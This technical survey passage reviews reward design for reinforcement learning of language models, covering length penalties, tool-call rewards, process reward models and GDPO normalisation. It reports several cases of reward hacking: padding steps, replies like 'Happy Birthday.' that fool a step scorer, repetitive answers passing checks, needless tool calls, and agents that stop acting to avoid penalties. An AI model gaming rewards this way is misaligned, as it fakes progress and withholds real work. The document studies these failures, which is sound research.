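GFPO had milder effects. Shrivastava and colleagues compared it with GRPO on Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model. Both rewards already included a length penalty, which hadn't stopped answers from growing during training. The version of GFPO that keeps the answers with the most reward per token cut the average length on AIME 2025 from 14,800 tokens to 12,000, while accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.5%. On Omni-MATH, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.4%. None of the accuracy differences was statistically significant.

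Shrivastava and colleagues also divided the AIME problems by difficulty. Every method solved 98–99% of the easy ones. On the hardest quarter, GRPO solved 26.6% and most versions of GFPO solved slightly fewer. The version that keeps more answers on hard problems solved 27%. The small losses on the hardest problems are in the direction the break-even rule predicts.

### When shorter answers stay accurate

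Several rows of the table show shorter answers with equal or higher accuracy, so a length charge doesn't always reduce skill. Under the break-even rule, this can happen whenever the removed tokens added nothing to the chance of success, and reasoning models write many such tokens. On AIME, most of the reduction for *DLER*'s 7B model came from wrong answers, which shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131, while correct answers shrank from 245 to 108.

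Hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones, so longer answers can be wrong more often even if length itself does no harm. Shrivastava and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. On 72% of the AIME 2025 questions that a GRPO-trained version of Phi-4-reasoning sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, the longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

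The successful designs also left room for necessary work. The step bonus doesn't penalize a long correct answer, and a 4,000-token limit doesn't reward shortening an answer that already fits. Training must also keep including hard problems that the model sometimes solves. When *DLER*'s method was applied to Nemotron-8B, a stronger model, answers became 55% shorter, but AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, while MATH accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 95.0%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to public training problems that were too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down, to the original model. AIME accuracy returned to 66.7%, with answers still 46% shorter than before training.

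Some of the gains may come from extra practice on maths problems rather than the length charge, because the table compares trained models with their starting points. In Lee and colleagues' control run, which rewarded correctness with no length charge, MATH answers became 26% shorter and accuracy stayed at 88.8%.

Token limits on tests can also favour short answers. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 13,298 tokens per answer on AIME, and the test cut off any answer that reached 16,384. Some answers probably never finished, so a model that finishes sooner can score higher on this test without reasoning better.

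### Tool calls under a price

The same rule applies to tool calls, but a model that skips a call can miss information it has no other way to get. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions with the help of image tools. An earlier version of its reward gave a perfect tool score for making no calls, and the model stopped using tools altogether. The revised score is zero for no calls, full for one call and lower for each further call, with a separate bonus for using a tool at all. This change ended the collapse in tool use, but the new score also rewards one call on questions that don't need any.

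Another design measures waste against the group's own successes. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) scores an attempt by

$$\exp(-\alpha\,|N_{\text{call}} - N_{\text{optimal}}|),$$

where $N_{\text{optimal}}$ is the smallest number of calls in any successful attempt at the task. This is the counterpart of judging length against the shortest correct answer, and it adjusts to tasks that need many calls. Its weak point is luck. If one attempt guesses the answer without a tool, the standard becomes zero calls, and every attempt that looked the answer up loses points.

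Penalizing tool use during training can remove redundant calls without sacrificing correct answers. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes a method called OTC-PO that does this.

Tool use can drop even when the reward doesn't penalize it. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a 1.5B-parameter model trained with ReTool, which rewards the final result. The model increasingly answered without tools while its training accuracy improved. But a method designed to preserve tool use did better on held-out problems, a gap that the rising training accuracy had hidden.

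### Tool calls that earn a bonus

Rewarding tool calls creates the opposite problem. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a chemistry agent with a reward for making all the calls in a reference solution and no penalty for extra ones. The agent averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions, and about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes it reached its call limit without giving an answer. It still scored well on the rewarded measure because it made 98% of the required calls. When the reward also included precision, the share of calls that were needed, the agent stayed within 0.1 of the reference number and always finished.

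Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, tested both halves of such a reward separately. Suppose a job has $n$ sub-tasks and the agent solves $s$ of them with $k$ calls. Recall is $s/n$ and precision is $s/k$. Their harmonic mean, known as F1, simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{k+n}.$$

For a job with four sub-tasks, the three rewards are as follows.

| What the agent does | Recall | Precision | F1 |
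|---|---|---|---|
| solves one sub-task with one call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| solves all four with five calls | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| solves all four with twenty calls | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

With recall alone, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns fell sharply, the agent became too cautious for multi-step tasks, and training collapsed later. F1 kept both the number of turns and training stable.

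The break-even rule shows why. Under recall, another call raises the expected reward if it has any chance of solving a further sub-task. Under precision, that chance must exceed $s/k$, so if the first call succeeds, a second cannot raise the expected reward. Under F1, the chance must exceed $s/(k+n)$, which is half the current reward. This threshold is zero while the agent has solved nothing, and it reaches 3/7, or 43%, after the agent solves three of four sub-tasks in three calls. Unlike a uniform charge, F1 therefore doesn't initially penalize extra calls on a task where the agent is struggling.

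*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards covering the reference calls but penalizes calls beyond an allowance. On a task that needs four calls, the model can make six without a penalty.

A bonus for tool use can encourage needless calls even if it is given only for correct answers. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge part of an image, and added 0.1 to the reward for a correct answer that used the tool. With this bonus, calling the tool raises the expected reward even if it lowers the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 87%, since 0.87 × 1.1 is about 0.96. The bonus made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often both on questions it would otherwise have got wrong and on those it could already answer. Both the helpful and harmful effects of calling the tool increased. Qwen3-VL, which had prior exposure to this kind of tool,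 changed less.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that a bonus for successful tool use raised the rate of use to 100% but improved accuracy only marginally. However, removing tools from the start of training lowered final accuracy, so practice with tools can help a model even if it seldom uses them by the end.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports rewarding tool use early in training and then stopping. It rewarded tool use in a first stage and only correct answers in a second. In the second stage, the model still made about three to five calls per question, compared with about one when it had trained on answers alone. In the first stage, rewarding any call led to many redundant ones, while rewarding only calls that affected the answer led to few calls and little exploration.

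In *VideoBrain*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the reward depend on whether a question needs the tool. Their model sees 16 frames of a long video and can request more. Before training, they sorted the questions by comparing the model's answers from those 16 frames with the answers of a larger model that could request more frames. If the first 16 frames were enough, a correct answer received an extra 0.5 only when the model requested no more. If they were not enough, a correct answer received the extra 0.5 only when the model requested more frames, and a wrong answer received 0.2 if the model had requested them.

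On LVBench, a test with videos of 30 to 140 minutes, the model scored 41.3% using 21.6 frames on average. Without these reward terms it scored 39.0% using 23.3 frames, so they seem to have raised accuracy and reduced frame use, although the differences are small. However, the sorting happens only once, so if the model later learns to answer a question from the first 16 frames, it still earns a reward for asking for more.

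## Rewards and penalties for intermediate steps

Rewarding a tool call only requires checking that the call happened, while rewarding good steps requires judging each step with a trained model or fixed rules. With either method, the policy can learn to write steps that score well but don't help solve the problem.

### How to score a step

A *process reward model* (PRM) reads a problem and a partial solution, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a typical reward for step $z_t$ of a solution to problem $x$:

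$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_t).$$

Labels for training such a model are expensive. PRM800K, the most widely used set, has about 800,000 human judgements of steps but covers only 12,000 problems. Cheaper methods sample several continuations from a step and count how many reach the right answer, or use another language model to check the step.

The textbook warns that a PRM may reward steps that merely look valid, so the policy learns to "sound correct while becoming less reliable". A PRM is trained on a limited set of solutions, and reinforcement learning then favours any text the PRM scores highly, including text unlike anything in that set.

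Rules are harder to exploit but cover less of an agent's behavior. For example, a rule can check that an agent read a file before overwriting it, but not that the file was relevant to the task.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques, with a process reward for resembling human ones. When the reward measured recall, the share of human points that the model also made, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark scores fell. The researchers switched to F1, which had kept tool use stable in *ASTRA*. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, apparently because the language model that compared the critiques gave credit for repeats. The researchers then instructed that language model to check for repetition first.

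DeepSeek tried a PRM early in its work on DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company abandoned it because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and because a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. This was one team's conclusion in January 2025, and later experiments show that the results depend heavily on how the step scores are combined.

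### Adding up the scores

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their PRM gives good steps positive scores and bad steps negative ones. Ten steps that score 0.9 each are worth 9 in total, and an eleventh that restates the tenth could add another 0.9. (With the textbook's reward the pressure reverses. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the sum.)

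One of their examples is a nine-step attempt to rotate a complex number about a point. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The table gives the PRM's score for each step and the credit the step receives under two rules.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
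| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The PRM scored these steps sensibly, but the model would have received a higher total if it had stopped after step 3 (2.71 instead of 2.54). Training on such sums therefore teaches the model to plan without ever solving the problem.

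Cheng and colleagues instead train the policy to maximise the score of its worst step,

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)].$$

Every step up to and including the worst one, step 7 here, gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get no credit. Adding a step can never raise the minimum score, so padding no longer helps. Training uses a smooth version, which weights each score by $\exp(-r_i/T)$ so that the lowest scores count most.

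Averaging would also cap the total, but padding can still raise the score. A solution with three correct steps out of four averages 0.75, and adding six trivially correct steps brings it to 0.9.

#### Collapse at step 25, or at step 270

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems. When they summed the scores for intermediate steps, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

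With the minimum, the model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from an outcome reward alone. It also matched the outcome-trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. But these figures come from each run's best checkpoint. At step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing.

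The PRM scores each step from the text so far, so its scores can't reflect that no solution follows. Using the minimum step score doesn't help, because a single harmless sentence contains no bad step. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

The researchers stopped this by combining the minimum with an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. That is 5 points higher than with the outcome reward alone, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combination and 60.0% with the outcome reward alone. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were about 46.0% and 45.3%, respectively. Two other base models also did better with the combination, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

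Training could fail even with this combination. When the researchers doubled the process rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that passed as correct, and training collapsed within five updates of their first appearance. Neither the answer check nor the PRM detected the repetition.

### Penalties for bad moves

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi observe that a computer can easily detect that an agent ran a destructive command or phoned someone outside business hours, but can rarely confirm that the agent is getting closer to its goal. They therefore keep the outcome reward and add a penalty for each verified bad move, applied to that move's tokens. They also give credit for a smaller set of required moves, such as completing a bank's identity check. The penalty meets the condition from their variance argument because early in training some rollouts make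 the bad move and others don't.

#### The inaction trap

Suppose four attempts at a proof all fail, after 0, 1, 2 and 5 invalid commands, and each invalid command subtracts 0.1 from the reward. If the reward has no other terms, GRPO gives the attempts advantages of 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. The attempt with no invalid commands gets the highest advantage, even though it may contain no commands at all.

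Li and Shi tested this on miniF2F, a set of competition theorems for the proof checker Lean. They compared five process signals, using three runs of a 30-billion-parameter model for each. They wrote down in advance the easiest way to game each signal. A *tactic* is one command in a Lean proof.

| Signal | Result in three runs |
|---|---|
| credit for any valid tactic | kept solving theorems in all three |
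| credit for progress towards the proof | kept solving theorems in all three |
| the same credit, but only if the proof succeeds | kept solving theorems in all three, most consistently |
| penalty for failed tactics, plus a credit | collapsed in two, reached full success in one |
| penalty for failed tactics alone | collapsed in all three |

With the penalty alone, the easiest way to avoid errors was not to attempt proofs, and success fell to essentially zero in every run. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

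Li and Shi conclude that signals survive when they are hard to game, but their table only partly supports this. They had classed the credit for any valid tactic as gameable, since a model can write valid tactics that make no progress, yet that credit survived every time. The sweep is good evidence against using a penalty alone, but only weak evidence about gaming in general. Results also varied so much between runs that they report only which signals survived and don't rely on the exact success rates.

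#### Fewer violations, and sometimes no more skill

Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where agents act by running shell commands, five times with a penalty for harmful commands and five times without it.

| Per episode | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| violations | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |

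The small difference in success rate is within the noise. Violations fell by more than 80%, and not because the agent did less. But the model solves only a tenth of the tasks, so its success rate has little room to fall, and the experiment can't show whether the penalty would make a capable agent less successful. Results on simpler administration and customer-service tasks are somewhat reassuring, because the agents kept a high success rate while their violations fell from nearly every episode to almost none.

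A third experiment improved an agent's behaviour without improving its skill. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs that were far too hard for it. They added process terms that rewarded running tests and making edits, and penalized repeating a failed command or leaving an edit untested. With the outcome reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the process terms, it took 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and the penalized habits became rarer. It fixed essentially none of the bugs with either reward. Part of the increase in productive actions follows directly from the process terms, which rewarded those actions.

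#### Verified progress

Theorem proving is one of the few fields where a computer can verify progress. Lean lists the goals that a proof still has to establish, and a drop from three goals to two is real progress. Li and Shi rewarded every such drop, in addition to giving an outcome reward for a finished proof. The idea resembles the potential functions in reward shaping theory.

On algebra problems from miniF2F, a 4-billion-parameter model given credit for intermediate steps reached a success rate of 0.9 after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 for the outcome reward alone. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 5.4 and 8.5, and three of the five outcome-only runs broke down before finishing. All the runs that finished reached full success under both rewards, so the credit made training faster and more reliable but did not improve the final result. Repeated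 runs were needed because an earlier single run had shown a 2.4-times speed-up, but Li and Shi found a slowdown when they ran the same configuration again.

Rewards for the form of the work did worse. Rewarding the model for well-formed tactics, or for reading a file before writing to it, limited performance because the model kept optimising the reward after it had mastered the task. General rules such as these did more damage in simulated airline customer service. The agent could satisfy "confirm before calling" by never making the risky calls, and it stopped making them within a few iterations.

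Credit for verified progress is also useful only if the model sometimes earns it. For software repair, the natural measure of progress is the share of failing tests that a fix makes pass. In two thirds of the 48 repair tasks that Li and Shi examined, only one test was failing, so the measure was the same as the outcome. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero in all 156 attempts, and GRPO cannot learn from a credit that no attempt earns. Running the untrained model a few times is enough to discover this before training.

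#### Four rules and their limits

Li and Shi draw four rules for designing penalties:

1. Penalize a specific action that a program can verify, never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action, so that the model has something to move towards.
4. Make sure the model sometimes takes the correct action, if necessary by showing it a few examples, and choose a target that is hard to game.

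The fourth rule excludes a learned judge. In the airline tests, a model that critiqued its own output detected failures much better than the written rules did (F1 of 0.63 against 0.23). But using its judgments as the training reward did not help the agent, whose score went from 0.01 to 0.00. The score rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the written rules.

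In another customer-service test, a rule-based penalty gave an average success rate of 0.33 over three runs, and a self-critic gave zero. One complete success and two complete failures would produce the reported spread of 0.47, although Li and Shi call the rule decisive in every run.

They acknowledge that their clearest result on harm comes from a model that rarely succeeds and that they had to identify every penalty by hand. They built the method for agents that make real phone calls but have so far tested it only on substitutes.

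### A weak guide to the final result

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a process score predicts the quality of the finished work for agents that build prediction models from tables of data. Before penalties, the agents' reward gives 55% of its weight to predictive performance, 30% to a checklist for code and working method, and 15% to coverage of the plan. The agents never saw the details of the checklist. A hidden test measured the quality of each final model.

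Within a task, the rank correlation between an agent's final reward and its hidden-test quality averaged 0.296, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. That is low for a reward in which performance has more than half the weight. The correlation was 0.176 for only the rewards before the final submission.

The reward could also mislead someone choosing how to organise an agent's work. Tsymbalov and colleagues compared seven ways of doing so. An agent with no fixed stages had the highest average reward, 0.647, but the lowest quality, 0.527, largely because nearly a third of its runs ended without a valid submission. The agent with the highest quality, 0.754, had a reward of 0.600. When the researchers told agents to maximise the reward, it rose by 0.003 and quality fell by 0.050 in one version, while in another the reward rose by 0.014 and quality fell by 0.039.

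The experiment prompted these agents but did not train them on the reward, so it shows how loosely this process score tracks quality, but not what thousands of training updates to raise that score would do.

### What an accurate step score costs

One remedy is to score a step by how much it improves the chance of a correct answer, so text that merely looks right earns no reward. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra tokens, using 1,668 training runs on six small models. They set their hypotheses and main comparisons before running each study.

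For their main step reward, they cut each solution at five points. The model writes four continuations from each point, and the share that end correctly estimates the chance of success there. Each segment's credit is the change in that chance.

Each solution is cut at five points and continued four times from each, which makes 20 continuations. These are about half a solution long on average, so scoring one solution takes about as many tokens as generating ten more. This matches the measured share, as continuations accounted for 91% of all the tokens the model generated. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates, while training with the step reward made 50.

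| Comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Step reward minus outcome reward |
|---|---|
| same number of updates | +1.5 points |
| same training time | −7.8 points |
| same number of generated tokens | −14.3 points |

Versions that used less compute had smaller deficits. With one continuation per cut, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.8 points. In a further study with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues gave four step-reward variants as much training time as ordinary GRPO, and none beat it. The two closest trailed by 1.1 points, and one of those differences could be due to chance.

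In another experiment, Singh and colleagues ignored cost and varied the weight on the step reward. At low weights, accuracy stayed within 3 points of ordinary GRPO's. At a high weight, it fell from 25% to 12%, even though the step-level part of the updates still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as a separate estimate of the accuracy gradient. Solution length barely changed, so padding wasn't the cause. The model's output became much more random, and the researchers suspect that training over-optimised the reward. Evidently, even an accurate step score can do harm if it has too much weight.

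The results cover models of up to 4 billion parameters and maths problems with numeric answers. The variants were adapted from published methods, and some of the original papers reported gains. The study is strong evidence against judging a step reward by accuracy per update, but weaker evidence that no step reward can improve results enough to justify its overhead on larger models or longer tasks.

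### The case for process rewards

Process rewards are most useful when nobody can check the final answer reliably. In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) worked with search and calculation agents at Tencent, where most questions had no reference answer. Their method, RLTR, trains only the part of the agent that plans tool calls. A language model judges whether the calls gathered everything needed to answer the question, and repeated or faulty calls lower the reward.

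In this setting, the steps were easier to judge than the answers. On 925 hand-labelled cases, a judge model's assessments matched human labels 74.6% of the time for tool calls and 65.3% for final answers. After training, the planner's calls scored 8 to 13 percentage points higher on completeness than those of an agent trained on judged answers. RLTR rewards completeness, so this rise was expected. Better evidence comes from a public set of Chinese questions with known answers, where RLTR raised accuracy from 45.2% to 51.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 40.0% to 45.6% for a smaller one. Unlike the comparison agent, RLTR left the writing of answers to an untrained model, so the reward may not account for the whole gain.

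Rewards from a process reward model (PRM), which checks each step of a solution, can train a policy better than rewards based on known answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM on majority votes among 16 automatic checks of each step. The PRM outputs a judgment of each step with an explanation, then a single judgment of the whole solution. The policy's reward depended only on that final judgment, so adding steps did not add reward. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

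Shao's group found that random rewards can raise this model's scores, but a control run with random rewards showed no improvement here. The written explanations seem to matter, because a process reward model that judged each step without them reached only 44.1%.

The other good reason to use a process reward is to get sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first used worked examples to teach models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format. During reinforcement learning, a program extracted each claim, such as a move's chance of winning, and compared it with a chess engine's evaluation. An adaptive scheme set the weight of each kind of claim. The table compares this method with training only on the quality of the chosen move. A response is consistent if it chooses the move that its own analysis rates highest.

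| Model and reward | Best move found | Error in claimed chance of winning | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, outcome only | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, with process reward | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome only | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with process reward | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Before reinforcement learning, both models chose moves consistent with their analysis at least 96% of the time. Although outcome-only training made them far better at choosing moves, their explanations became much worse, and more than two thirds of the Llama model's moves contradicted the analysis that preceded them. The process reward prevented this decline without lowering accuracy.

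The process reward didn't noticeably raise accuracy either. On grade-school maths, Kim and colleagues measured 76.3% correct answers with it and 76.0% without it, while the share of correct arithmetic steps rose from 65.8% to 90.5%. The reward and the test measured the same features of the reasoning, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. But three language-model judges also preferred the chess explanations from the process-trained models, rating them 3.4 and 3.3 out of 5. Models trained on outcomes alone, without the worked examples, scored 2.6 and 2.3 at about the same accuracy.

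## Weights and separate normalisation

Any added term needs the right weight, and GRPO's division can cancel a weight altogether. In January 2026 Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, who also wrote *DLER*, proposed keeping every term but normalising each one separately before adding them together. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), restores some of the designer's control over weights. However, it still reinforces wrong answers for their formatting, and later tests of it have given sharply conflicting results.

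### Normalising before adding

Suppose a model makes a group of two attempts at a problem, and each attempt can earn one point for correctness and one for format. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −1 and +1 because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so the attempt that earned both points gets no more reinforcement than the attempt that earned one.

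GDPO takes three steps:

1. For each term $k$, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives an advantage $A_k$ for that term alone.
2. Multiply each $A_k$ by the term's weight and add the results: $A = w_1A_1 + \dots + w_nA_n$.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of problems, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

With equal weights, the totals 0 and 1 still lead to −1 and +1 after the second step, but 0 and 2 now lead to −2 and +2. The third step stops the updates from growing as the designer adds terms. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed the general idea of normalising several objectives to remedy reward hacking.

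Normalising each reward before adding them also gives more credit for rarer successes in the group. If a share $p$ of the attempts earns a yes-or-no point, each of those attempts gets a normalised score of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for it. Suppose that, of four attempts, one is correct but unformatted, two are wrong but formatted, and one is neither correct nor formatted. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO gives the correct attempt 0.73 and the formatted ones 0.42 each.

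Liu and colleagues overstate this benefit in one example. Of three attempts, two earn only the first term and one earns only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no learning signal. With equal weights, GDPO doesn't provide one either, because each attempt's advantages on the two terms cancel out, although the paper says GDPO's advantages would be non-zero.

### When every answer is wrong

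In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, four of them formatted, GRPO gave the formatted answers an advantage of +1 and the unformatted ones −1, whatever the format weight. With a format weight of 0.1, GDPO gives them +0.1 and −0.1 before the batch step, a lead of 0.2 for the formatted answers. If one of the formatted answers is correct, the weight has the same effect under GDPO, and the other three still lead the unformatted answers by 0.2. Under GRPO, their lead falls from 2 to 0.28.

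Wrong answers with correct formatting still become more common, but more slowly. If the two terms have equal weights, as in most of the published experiments, GDPO's advantages in a group where every answer is wrong are +1 and −1, the same as GRPO's.

The batch step can also undo part of the repair. It divides by the spread of advantages over all the problems, which is small when few groups contain a correct answer. Suppose half of the answers in every group are formatted, and formatting is unrelated to correctness. If the model solves each problem half the time, the ±0.1 in an all-wrong group stays at about ±0.1. If it solves each problem 1% of the time, the batch step raises this to ±0.34. If the batch contains no correct answers, the step raises it to ±1. The division enlarges the advantages of the rare correct answers by the same factor, so the size of the formatting term relative to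 the correctness term doesn't change within a batch. But in a batch with no correct answers, the advantages come only from formatting.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *LightningRL*, where they trained models that can write several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and another for speed. They used the same three steps, but report that speed still dominates the reward when every attempt is wrong, which often leads to reward hacking. They therefore kept only problems with at least one correct attempt and enough variation in speed. Without this filter, training reached a lower peak and eventually collapsed.

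### Format and correctness in tool calling

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, using the data and settings from *ToolRL*. They averaged five runs for each trained model.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
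| 3B | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did slightly better on both measures. Liu and colleagues take the 0% result as a sign that dropping the division makes training unstable, but the difference in scale between the two rewards could also explain it. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, and the small model began with the right format in only 5% of its outputs. Without the division, the format term was weak and had few successes to reinforce.

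In ordinary GRPO training on the same task, *SAW* (2026) found that the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward was still changing, so format isn't always the easy term to learn.

GDPO gives both terms the same spread, which discards the designer's choice to give correctness six times the range of the other term. To avoid this, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) subtracts each term's own mean but divides all the terms by one shared number, which preserves their relative sizes.

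### Maths with a 4,000-token limit

For maths, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained three models for 500 steps. The length reward was easier to earn, and the 1.5B model earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness reward dropped. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline after about 400 steps.

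| Model | AIME accuracy: untrained, GRPO, GDPO | AIME answers over the limit: untrained, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO on this hard test, but none of the three models regained its starting accuracy. With the smallest model, GDPO did better than GRPO on each of four other benchmarks. With the other two models, the differences were under one point and neither method was consistently better.

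The same team had reached 34.4% on AIME with the same 1.5B model in *DLER*, which counted an answer as wrong if it hit the 4,000-token limit. That rule never rewards a short wrong answer, whereas the length reward here gives one a full point. This may be why the length reward reduced accuracy, although other settings may also have differed between the two papers.

### Turning the length weight down

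Liu and colleagues tried making the length reward smaller. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the 7B model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong AIME answers barely changed at 0.75 and 0.5, moving by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. It rose clearly only at 0.25.

The break-even rule for length rewards suggests why. An answer that runs over the limit loses the length reward, so running over increases the expected total reward only if the extra tokens raise the chance of success by more than the length weight. This is impossible at a weight of 1. At 0.5 the gain must exceed 50 percentage points, which few problems are likely to offer, and at 0.25 it must exceed 25. (This is exact only for a plain sum of the rewards, since GDPO rescales both terms in every group.) A designer who halves a weight and sees no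 change could easily conclude that the term is harmless.

### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues then gave the length point only when the answer was correct. A short correct answer received a reward of 2, a long correct answer 1, and a wrong answer 0. The table shows the 7B model's results on AIME.

| Length point for | Training | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
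| – | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| short correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| short correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

This change helped more than any of the lower weights, but it also led to more overlong answers. A long attempt now has a higher expected reward than a short one whenever it more than doubles the chance of success. If short attempts solve a problem 10% of the time, a long one has to succeed more than 20% of the time. If short attempts succeed 60% of the time, a long one would have to succeed more than 120% of the time, which is impossible. As with other length penalties that apply only to correct answers, the pressure to be brief falls mostly on easy problems.

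Weights also began to work as expected. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

The evidence for combining GDPO with the conditional reward is promising but thin. Only that combination beat the untrained model on AIME, and its lead of 2.3 points amounts to less than one problem out of 30. With GRPO, the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy but lowered accuracy by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks.

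### A third term, for code that runs

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model on programming problems with two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and the conditional length reward. In a second version, they added another easy term, a point for code that runs without errors, which a program can earn even if it prints the wrong output.

| Benchmark | Tests passed, GRPO: two terms → three | Tests passed, GDPO: two terms → three | Programs with errors, GDPO: two terms → three |
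|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 67.2% → 68.1% | 68.3% → 67.8% | 23.5% → 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% → 65.6% | 65.8% → 65.6% | 13.2% → 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% → 69.5% | 71.2% → 69.4% | 5.6% → 1.8% |
| TACO | 45.1% → 44.4% | 48.4% → 45.1% | 36.2% → 28.0% |

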